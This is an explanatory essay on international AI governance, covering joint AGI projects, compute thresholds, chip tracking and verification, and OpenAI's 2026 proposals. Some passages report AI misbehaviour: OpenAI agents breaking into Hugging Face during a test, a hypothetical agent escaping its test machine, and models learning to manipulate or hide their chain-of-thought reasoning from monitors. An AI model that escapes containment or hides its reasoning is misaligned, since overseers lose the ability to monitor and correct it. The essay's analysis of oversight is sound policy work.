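Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Their consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would support it jointly, share the benefits and ban everyone else from doing the same work. Companies could still build narrow systems such as AlphaFold. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis deliberately did not address the hardest parts, which are getting states to agree to the ban and enforcing it.

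### Beside the companies or instead of them

The table shows who would decide about a company's own frontier models in each case.

| Joint project | Training | Release | Behaviour | Inspection | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety laboratory beside the companies | Company | Company | Company, after hearing advice | Company, unless it has agreed to give access | Company |
| AGI project beside the companies | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company |
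| AGI project that replaces the companies' work | Project | Project | Project | Project, or a separate inspectorate | Project's members |

Suppose an AGI project opens in Geneva, and Google lends it 50 researchers and a large amount of computing power. The project's council owns whatever the project builds. Meanwhile, Google trains the next version of Gemini, its main family of models, and releases it when it likes. If the project reaches AGI first, Google may lose customers to it, as it could to any competitor, but Google still makes all five decisions about Gemini. If Google reaches AGI first, the council has no say over Google's AGI.

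Google might even gain from the arrangement. Its researchers would return knowing the project's results, and governments would have paid for part of the research. A company in the lead would give up little by joining such a project, and it would look generous.

If the member states also made it illegal for anyone else to train a model above some threshold, Google would have to stop work on its most advanced general models, and the project would take over all five decisions. This would go further than anything OpenAI's leaders clearly asked for in 2023. The threshold would matter a lot because Gemini is both a product Google sells today and a step toward AGI. A high threshold might leave the current Gemini unaffected, while a low one could shut down much of Google's AI business.

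A ban would also need inspectors to catch anyone who trained a large model in secret, so it makes sense that Hassabis paired a CERN with an IAEA when he spoke in Paris. But he has not asked for the CERN to have exclusive rights. His remark that scientists would "do the final steps" together suggests that they would not also do them separately, but he may only have been describing what he hoped companies would choose to do.

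### Would one project spread power or concentrate it?

Hassabis thinks the leaders of AI companies have too much responsibility and wants new institutions to take on some of it. A joint project seems like a natural way to do that, but one that replaced the companies would also put the world's most powerful technology under one management.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought tentatively concluded that merging Western efforts into one would be a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate power. With several projects, if one company's leaders try to use AGI to gain political power, its rivals have systems of similar strength and good reasons to object. A small group that gained control of a single project would face much less resistance, because the project would have no domestic rival. Competition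 also keeps prices down and gives more people access.

They were unsure whether a single project would reduce racing. It would end the competition between Western companies, but it might alarm China into moving faster. They were also unsure whether it would reduce the risk of theft. It would have fewer places to guard and probably more help from the government, but it would be a more tempting target.

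At Davos, Hassabis said he thought researchers could solve the technical problems of safety if they had enough time and the best minds worked together. He worried that separate projects would race each other and make safe systems much harder to build. If he's right, several competing projects could be a poor safeguard, because each might cut corners and a serious accident at any one could harm everybody.

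Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defended government control for a different reason in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He did not trust private companies to keep superintelligence secure, and he preferred a government with courts, elections and a chain of command to a chief executive with almost none of these constraints. His point about companies is fair, but the constraints on government work only if judges and legislators know what the project is doing, which secrecy would make difficult.

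The two sides are partly worried about different disasters. People who mostly fear that AI will escape human control have a reason to want one careful project, while those who mostly fear that a few people will use AI to control everyone else have a reason to want several. The case for a single project would therefore get stronger with evidence that AI is very hard to control, and weaker with evidence that it is easy.

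An international project might avoid some of Forethought's objections, since its members could check each other as rival companies do now, but much would depend on how votes were allocated. The United States would probably supply most of the chips and researchers, so it seems unlikely to accept CERN's rule of one vote per state. If votes were instead weighted by contribution, the United States might control a project that other members had helped pay for.

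The project's location also matters, because an AGI is a set of files on computers, and a host government in a dispute with the other members could send soldiers to seize them, whatever the charter said. This has been less of a concern for CERN because France and Switzerland would gain little by seizing a particle accelerator. An AGI project could store the files in encrypted parts in several countries, so that no member could run the model without the others' agreement. But it would then have to protect every site, and a single member could block its work.

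On the 2024 podcast, Hassabis answered that the concentration of power would not last. Countries would cooperate to find safe ways of building AGI, and afterwards different countries and people could have their own AGIs. He did not want one system for the whole world. This plan would spread power if whoever controlled the first AGI was willing to share it. A charter could set a date or a test for handing over the technology, but it would also need to give someone the power to enforce the handover against the only organisation with an AGI.

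## Could an international agency check what AI companies do?

An authority that inspects superintelligence projects, or a joint project with the sole right to build AGI, would need a way to find out what companies are doing. OpenAI suggested in its 2023 post that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way", but did not explain how.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an agency has to check that companies accurately describe the large-scale computing they declare, and that nobody is doing such computing without declaring it. Whether it can do either by tracking compute and energy depends on how much of each a frontier model needs.

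### How much compute a model takes

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training above which special rules apply to a model. Regulators count it in operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. For language models, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

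Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 16 trillion tokens (1.6 × 10^13). The rule gives 9.6 × 10^25 operations, or about 10^26. If an advanced AI chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, it does about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days, so the company needs roughly 29,000 chips to finish training in that time. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including a share of the site's other equipment, the total is about 40 megawatts. That would power about 40,000 US homes, based on figures in *Trends in AI* (2026), a running record of the industry's growth by the research group Epoch AI.

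A training run of this size was among the largest in early 2025. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released that February, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above a threshold of 10^25 poses a systemic risk, and it gives the developer extra duties. Proposals for international agreements go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four that name a figure. Two would forbid the example run, with limits at 10^24 and 10^25. The other two, including *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), would require a licence for it and forbid only runs above 10^27.

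### What an inspector could see

Satellites could easily spot the example data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably show sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Sites that large need cooling towers or big chiller plants, which look out of place on a fairly small building. In one test, an image-classification program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. The 10-megawatt figure rests on that one analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

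Electricity records would also help an agency identify data centres, because most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre's demand hardly changes. The agency would still have many sites to check. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and that was probably too low.

The agency cannot tell from any of this what the chips are doing. Ansari (2026) pointed out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Nobody has published an error rate for attempts to make that distinction. The example site might equally be answering customers' questions with a model trained elsewhere.

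The problem gets worse as data centres grow. The largest one known, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At the rate in the example, it could complete the training run in less than two days. An agency could know where Colossus 2 is and how much electricity it uses without knowing whether its owner had crossed a threshold that week.

To check how much compute a company used to train a model, inspectors would have to go inside its facilities. With the company's records, they could multiply the number of chips by the time they ran and the rate at which they worked, then compare the result with the company's declaration. They would then know roughly how much compute went into the model, but not what it could do. OpenAI's claim therefore seems about right for deciding which companies to inspect. The other tasks it proposed for the authority, such as testing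 models and restricting their deployment, require access to the models themselves.

### The proposed checks

Ansari reviewed 20 ways of overseeing AI hardware and rated how ready each one was. The main ones for an inspectorate are these:

| Check | What an agency would learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers and cloud companies | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now |
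| Data centre inspection | Whether the equipment on site matches the declaration | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site does | Usable now for rough estimates |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Needs engineering work |
| Location checks by software | Roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering work |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip has done | Needs research |
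| Proof of training | Whether the declared training run really produced the model | Needs research |
| Chips that run only with several governments' approval | Whether all the governments have agreed to a training run | Speculative |

Reporting is easiest because cloud companies already record most of the information for billing. Software has used such records and measurements of chip activity to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy, though only where the operator was cooperating. Cloud records don't cover a company that trains models in its own data centres. Ansari also found that the EU, the UK and the United States had relied on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them.

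A registry would track every advanced chip from the factory to the scrapyard. This is feasible because so few companies are involved in making them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the fast memory they use, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. Epoch AI has already used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. It has matched only about 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips instead of hoping to find undeclared data centres.

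A registry records where a chip should be, and a location check can test whether it is there. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

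Inspectors could visit data centres without any new technology, and arms control treaties offer plenty of experience with such visits. But visits take a lot of staff, and inspectors see only what is happening that day. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to check a training run afterwards. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors would repeat selected stretches of the training on a computer that both sides trusted, to see whether they got the same result. Baker and colleagues also propose attaching devices to the chips to record their power use or the data passing between them. Some of these devices could be added to chips that companies have already installed.

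Meters inside the chips would measure computing most exactly. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and a rival government would have little reason to trust them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have them. He estimates that the checks a treaty most needs would take six to eight years or more in total. By then, chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries, which would make it harder to require meters in every new chip. Ansari thinks manufacturing could spread as early as 2032.

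People are another source of information. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence among their six layers of verification. These need little preparation, because a large training run involves many employees, any of whom might report a violation. It is unclear how well they would work, since that depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually be confident in verification, but that the technical layers will probably not withstand a determined state without substantial further research.

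A national regulator could start with reports and inspections, which fits OpenAI's suggestion that countries act before an international agency does. The last stage of OpenAI's plan, in which rival states rely on the agency's findings, depends on equipment that nobody has built yet. Most of it would not get built just because companies agreed to adopt it, since chipmakers would have to change their designs.

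### Why thresholds age

A fixed compute threshold can become too low or too high over time. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a threshold that only one model exceeds today will soon apply to many. Epoch AI extrapolated from past trends and expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. An agency might not have the staff to inspect them all, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less compute, which is why Altman told the Senate that a threshold might have to come down.

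Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more so. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient in six years, or nearly twice as efficient each year. Their largest models used only a ten-millionth of the compute in the example, so the result may not hold for frontier models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggested a 60-fold gain every year. Commenters disputed this, though one also thought that threefold was too low.

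With a twofold yearly gain, a developer could match the example model using a tenth of the compute after a little over three years. With a threefold gain, this would take about two years, and with a 60-fold gain, about seven months. A tenth of the compute means 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, a site too small for satellite images to show reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that as thresholds fall, finding undeclared sites is the first part of enforcement to fail. Tracking chips holds up better because the agency follows each chip, however few a developer needs.

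Efficiency gains may also be speeding up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Since early 2026, the loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. More compute may explain part of this, so the faster fall doesn't directly measure efficiency, but a threshold based on the older trend could become outdated much sooner than expected.

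Pretraining is also only the first stage of training. In the second, reinforcement learning, developers have the model attempt tasks such as writing code and reward it for doing well. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that pretraining loss, which OpenAI has proposed as a basis for shared limits, does not capture this second stage. A compute threshold can capture it if the rules count compute from both stages, but two models with the same total may still differ a lot in ability, depending on how their developers divided the compute between the stages.

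Compute that a model uses after training is harder to regulate. A model often does better if it reasons at length before answering, or if it tries a problem many times and picks the best attempt. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute per answer. None of the legal thresholds the paper reviews creates a duty for compute at the time of use.

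As a possible fix, Ord (2025) suggested in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that the rules cover every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus any model above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, that was trained to benefit from a lot of computation during use. This would cover more of the dangerous models, but someone would have to judge which smaller models qualified. Ord also noted that the extra computation only helps up to a point, and that older models would waste most of it. Aguirre would go further and cap the computing power an AI system may use when running, as well as in training.

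Compute is still useful for a first sorting of projects. Its main advantage over Altman's preferred test, which is what a model can do, is that an agency can estimate compute before the model exists. The agency could use compute to decide which projects to watch, then test the finished models to decide which rules should apply to them. It would have to revise the compute threshold often, perhaps every year.

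### Chips compared with uranium

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. AI and nuclear technology are most alike in the equipment they need and least alike in what that equipment produces.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Enriched uranium and plutonium, and the plants that make them | Advanced chips, and the factories and machines that make them |
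| What can be copied | Designs, but not the material | The trained model itself |
| Who owns it | Mostly governments in the early years | Mostly private companies |
| What inspectors can measure | The amount and type of material | Chips, electricity and operations, but not ability |
| What inspection could expose | Plant designs and industrial secrets | Models, code and data, some of it with military value |

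The most common objection is that AI is software. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but AI capabilities offer nothing comparable to count or measure. Mauricio Baker, who later led the study of verification layers, answered this objection in 2023. According to Hatz, Baker thought verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control if inspectors focused on chips and governments prepared the methods early.

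That reply works well for training, which needs thousands of chips in one place or at least working together, but less well for a finished model. A country can lose only a fixed amount of uranium, while someone who obtains a model can copy it as often as they like, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original. Even an agency with perfect records of every chip could do nothing about a model that its developer had already published. Frontier model files can reach terabytes, which may make theft a little easier to notice.

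Inspectors can also distinguish reactor fuel from weapons material by measuring how enriched the uranium is. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically need about 90%. But the same AI chips can train a weather model, a chatbot or a system that helps design weapons, so inspectors who count a company's chips can estimate its computing capacity but can't tell what it is using them for.

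Scarcity helps an agency only if the states that control the supply cooperate. Nuclear exports are restricted by states, partly through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and not by the IAEA. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that a similar agency for compute would also depend on action by states outside the agency. That dependence would give the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands a lot of influence over a body meant to be international.

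Private ownership looks like less of an obstacle. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) treats the chemical weapons and nuclear treaties as the two strongest precedents for inspecting AI. Chemical weapons inspectors visit commercial plants, which have to admit them because their governments joined the treaty, just as reactor operators admit the IAEA.

Secrecy is a harder problem. An inspector with full access to an AI company's computers might be able to copy the model itself, a greater loss than a nuclear inspector memorising part of a reactor's design. Baker and colleagues propose that machines vetted by both sides examine the data, so that inspectors never see it. They would also limit inspections to projects that use thousands of chips for months. Neither measure entirely removes the conflict between secrecy and verification, because withholding information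 leaves a company with less evidence of what it is doing. Hatz cites research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China which found that sharing more complex technologies required more trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information.

Some critics reject the IAEA as a model because of its record, or because states do not agree about the dangers of AI as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, replied that most assessments consider the agency a success at building consensus and monitoring compliance. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it gained wider powers over decades as more states accepted them. An AI agency could grow the same way, but it would have less time. Thirteen years passed between the IAEA's founding and the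 start of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two thirds a year, a model that took 29,000 chips to train at the start of such a period could be trained on a single chip by the end.

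## What has OpenAI asked for in 2026?

Between February and November 2026, OpenAI and its leaders proposed a federal testing programme, several versions of an international body, and limits on how capable AI may become. The most detailed plan would let the US government test a model but not stop its release. The plans that would slow development are much vaguer about who would do this.

OpenAI's main new concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, OpenAI wrote that it already saw early signs of this and expected it to push companies and countries to compete harder.

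### A global body with China as a member

Altman again made the IAEA comparison at a summit in India in February. By May, OpenAI was more specific, supporting a global body led by the United States with China as a member. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report, the body would likely develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk deployments.

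A body with these tasks could publish a test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons, or warn its members about a newly found weakness, but it could not enter a company's data centre or forbid a release. Under the control test, it would only advise, and OpenAI would keep all five decisions unless member governments turned the advice into law.

Including China answers the objection that rules for American companies would let Chinese ones overtake them. It also makes the body harder to set up, because China would have to join an organisation led by its main rival.

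### A federal agency that tests models but cannot block them

OpenAI published its blueprint for the United States on 2 June. It relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department that already tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, pay for it properly and let it hire technical staff quickly at competitive salaries. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would go through a compulsory evaluation:

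1. Before releasing a model to the public, the developer gives it to CAISI, which tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.
2. CAISI recommends ways to reduce the risks.
3. The developer decides whether to release the model. It publishes the findings and explains how it responded to them.
4. If CAISI misses a deadline fixed by law, the developer may release the model without penalty.

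OpenAI said explicitly that CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments". CAISI might, for example, find that a new model is extremely good at hacking into software and recommend a three-month delay while the owners of important systems make repairs. The developer could publish the recommendation, explain why it disagreed and release the model the same day.

Some things might still restrain it. Customers and legislators would see the findings, and OpenAI opposes any blanket exemption from liability for severe harms. Federal agencies would also have to stop using unevaluated frontier models, so a company that sells to the government would have a reason to cooperate with CAISI even after the deadline. As written, though, the rule requires only that a model has been evaluated, so a model that did badly would still satisfy it.

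The blueprint would also require developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and guard unreleased models against theft. Each large developer would hire an independent auditor every year to check that it was following the rules. Organisations certified by CAISI would make separate technical assessments, covering progress towards self-improving AI and powerful models used only internally. Covering internal models adds to OpenAI's 2023 proposal, which left internal use unclear. The assessors would report to CAISI, which could advise the rest of the government.

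OpenAI wrote in the blueprint that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. That is hard to reconcile with letting each developer decide on its own releases. The company's reasons for leaving that decision to developers seem mostly practical: CAISI needs to become competent before it takes on more responsibility, frequent small releases are useful, and several sources of expertise are better than a "single institutional gatekeeper". The deadline would stop an agency from blocking a model by never finishing its tests.

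These are sensible worries, particularly about a small new agency. But they don't justify denying CAISI the power to act when it has finished its tests on time and found something very dangerous. Congress could give it both a deadline and a veto. OpenAI did allow for CAISI to gain responsibilities later, but it didn't name a veto as one of them.

### What would happen to state laws

OpenAI wants the federal law to start from California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It calls this "reverse federalism", because the states work out the rules first and Congress then adopts them. The federal law would override state laws on the same frontier risks. States could still legislate on matters such as electricity, AI education and the protection of young people.

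OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argued that testing the most advanced systems takes expertise, resources and access that no state can fully match. That is a good argument for federal testing, but less clearly one for stopping states from doing anything further. Preemption would give companies one set of rules on these risks, but a state that considered CAISI too weak could not give its own regulator the power to block a release.

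The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an annotated version of the blueprint, warned that Congress could override state laws quickly, while the federal system would take years to build. There are no agreed methods yet for measuring self-improvement or the risk of losing control of a model, and no certified assessors. If Congress overrode state laws first, there might be no working rules until the federal system was ready. OpenAI's wording would delay preemption until the federal framework is "in place", but a framework can be in place legally long before an agency has the staff to run it.

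The Institute for Security and Technology also found that important terms were undefined. The duties to evaluate models and protect whistleblowers and the principle on liability all refer to "severe risk", and a company could dispute what that covers. The markup compares "critical safety incident" with a similar term in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. The meaning of that term was still unsettled four years later.

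A hypothetical example illustrates its point about CAISI's capacity. If five laboratories each release six models a year, CAISI has 30 to evaluate. Three teams that each need six weeks per model can evaluate 26 a year. Even if the companies spaced their releases evenly, four models would reach the public without a finished evaluation, and the companies would have broken no rule. A government could also deliberately weaken the system by cutting CAISI's budget.

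In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, quoted a commentator's complaint that it was unclear what should happen if CAISI's tests, or the company's own, suggested that a model was too dangerous to deploy.

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic, one of its closest competitors, proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which the government could block or reverse a deployment. OpenAI could probably have asked for a similar veto over release without being alone.

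### An organisation that could slow development

Six days after publishing the blueprint, OpenAI asked for something potentially much stronger at the international level. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that an international organisation should ultimately coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One goal would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety research and society's defences could keep up.

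Their first reason was that competition among companies and among countries makes it difficult for anyone to slow down alone. Their second was that they expected AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. They thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff by March 2028.

How much control OpenAI would lose depends on what "coordinated action" means. If the organisation could order a slowdown, it would have at least a partial veto over training, a power OpenAI's leaders did not clearly give the inspectorate they proposed in 2023. If it could only host talks about a slowdown, each company could refuse to slow down. Altman and Pachocki described the goal but did not specify a voting rule, inspectors or penalties.

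The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* noted that the request was in tension with OpenAI's own goals, the first of which was to build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki would answer that they need one to make enough progress on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. But an automated researcher that finds better safety methods can probably find better ways to train models too. An organisation trying to slow development would therefore have to decide quite early whether to restrict automated research. If it exempted that research as safety work, it might leave the main driver of progress unrestricted.

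### Access for those who follow the rules

Altman made his next proposal in a Financial Times article on 1 July, calling for a US-led international forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. The forum would set standards and provide impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and dangers. As an incentive, it would also make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

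A country that wants the best AI for its hospitals and cyber defence but has no company capable of building it could join the forum and adopt its safety standards. Its hospitals could then buy the models, but the country would risk losing access if it dropped the standards. Membership would be worth more to it than breaking the rules, so inspectors wouldn't have to force it to comply. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and get help with civil nuclear power.

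This should work best on countries that depend on American technology and have no good alternative. A country could turn to Chinese companies instead, and Hassabis estimated in January that the best of them were only about six months behind. If China joined the forum and its companies applied the same conditions, countries would have no other supplier to turn to, which is another reason for OpenAI to want China included.

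The incentive is much weaker for the companies that build frontier models, whose behaviour matters most. A bank that breaks the forum's rules can lose access to OpenAI's models, but this penalty would not work on OpenAI itself. To discipline a developer, governments would need to close their markets to it or stop its supply of chips. The forum would need some power of this kind to "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs", as Altman wrote it could.

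Who controls access would also matter. If the forum decided which countries qualified, OpenAI would lose some of its power over release because it could no longer choose its customers freely. Members would have to accept the supplier's rules if OpenAI or the US government decided instead. The United States already had some of this power. In June, a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access had briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. Other countries might well see a US-led forum as a gentler form of the same control. The arrangement could also be good for OpenAI's business, since the reward for joining is access to products it sells.

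Altman named aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as precedents. SiliconANGLE considered enforcement the open question, since outsiders have little view of what happens in the data centres where frontier models are trained. It also reported that analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had argued that the G7 group of rich democracies should accept the industry's offer to help set standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

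### Common standards, and a speech to the Security Council

By September, OpenAI was concentrating on technical standards. In June, it had already helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can check. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* described a network of national institutions that use the same methods and accept each other's evidence. If CAISI had tested a model, for example, the British government could rely on the results without repeating every test.

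In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, OpenAI proposed a way to align national and international standards, and common ways to measure risks and report incidents. It wanted the United States to lead. Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that AI safety institutes around the world would help set the standards through CAISI. The standards would cover self-improving AI, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*.

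Classifying incidents in the same way could be quite useful. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, gets out of the computer on which a company is testing it. One company might call that a software fault and another an emergency, and a government that received both reports would not know which to worry about. An agreed scale would solve this, as the nuclear industry's seven-point scale does for accidents.

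An OpenAI official told Curi that the company also wanted the standards to include incidents during testing, before a model's release. The June blueprint had asked for reports of critical incidents "involving deployed models". In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. The blueprint's reporting requirement might not have covered that incident, so the September proposal was stronger on this point.

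On 23 September, Altman spoke to the UN Security Council at its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He said the two main dangers were that people could lose control of the future to AI and that AI could give too few people too much power. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that Altman asked for common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping humans in charge, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted rapid incident reports and secure channels between governments, technical experts and infrastructure operators.

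Altman went further on training than OpenAI's blueprint had. He told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. By the first statement, he probably meant that a company cannot excuse a known risk by calling it small. Taken literally, it would end frontier development, because nobody can show that the risk is zero. The second statement could work as a rule, though it would change nothing if companies judged their own cases. If an outside body judged them, that body would have a veto over training.

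Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and should go through democratic processes and governments that answer to their people, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The day before, President Trump had told the UN that the United States, which OpenAI wanted to lead its plan, rejected global attempts to regulate AI.

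He also said that OpenAI was not in a race that prevented it from slowing down, and that it had slowed down alone before and would do so again. OpenAI usually argues for shared rules on the grounds that a careful company falls behind. Both claims can be true if a company can delay briefly without falling behind, but not for long. In that case, shared rules are most necessary for long slowdowns, which companies would also find hardest to agree on.

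### Limits that move with the evidence

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. A developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin reported that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it, and that they thought every frontier laboratory should make the same commitment.

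In the post, OpenAI explained that it looks at AI from commercial, national and human points of view. Competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, and countries want the most capable systems for their security. For these reasons, the company considered it imperative to keep building. The reason for limits is that people should keep their freedom and their control over the future, which competition between companies or countries will not protect by itself.

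The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI has tried not to train models on whether this reasoning looks good, so that training does not directly reward them for hiding anything in it.

Pachocki explained in September why this was becoming less reliable, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He said models now mix their reasoning with messages that the company has to supervise, and are getting better at manipulating their reasoning and at solving problems without writing anything down. If he is right, the first threshold may be close, and OpenAI could be among the first companies that have to stop at it.

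### How perplexity would measure progress

The laboratories would need a common measure to know when a model reaches a threshold. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ" that it has.

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the model was certain and right, the loss is zero. If it gave the right token a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69, and at 25% it is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

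average loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^(average loss)

A model with an average loss of 1.0 has a perplexity of 2.72, and one with a loss of 0.5 has a perplexity of 1.65. A perplexity of 2.72 is roughly equivalent to choosing between 2.72 equally likely tokens each time. The typical probability given to the right token is 1/2.72, or about 37%, for the first model and about 61% for the second. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity for all models.

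Pachocki considers this a measure of intelligence because predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, and both require a model to pick up the patterns in the text. A file of a million tokens can be compressed to about 180 kilobytes with a loss of 1.0, and to half that with a loss of 0.5. A model that has learned how a program works can predict its next line better than one that has only learned which words often go together.

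OpenAI published its own scores with the proposal, although they help competitors see where it stands. It reports the average loss on its internal code, which is the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, or a perplexity of about 2.69, according to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) in the German trade publication KIberblick.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over a compute threshold, which goes out of date as training methods improve. Equally good models get the same perplexity score regardless of how much compute was used to train them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. A commentator he quoted doubted that it was exactly the right measure for controlling the pace of development, but thought this advantage made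 it much better than compute alone.

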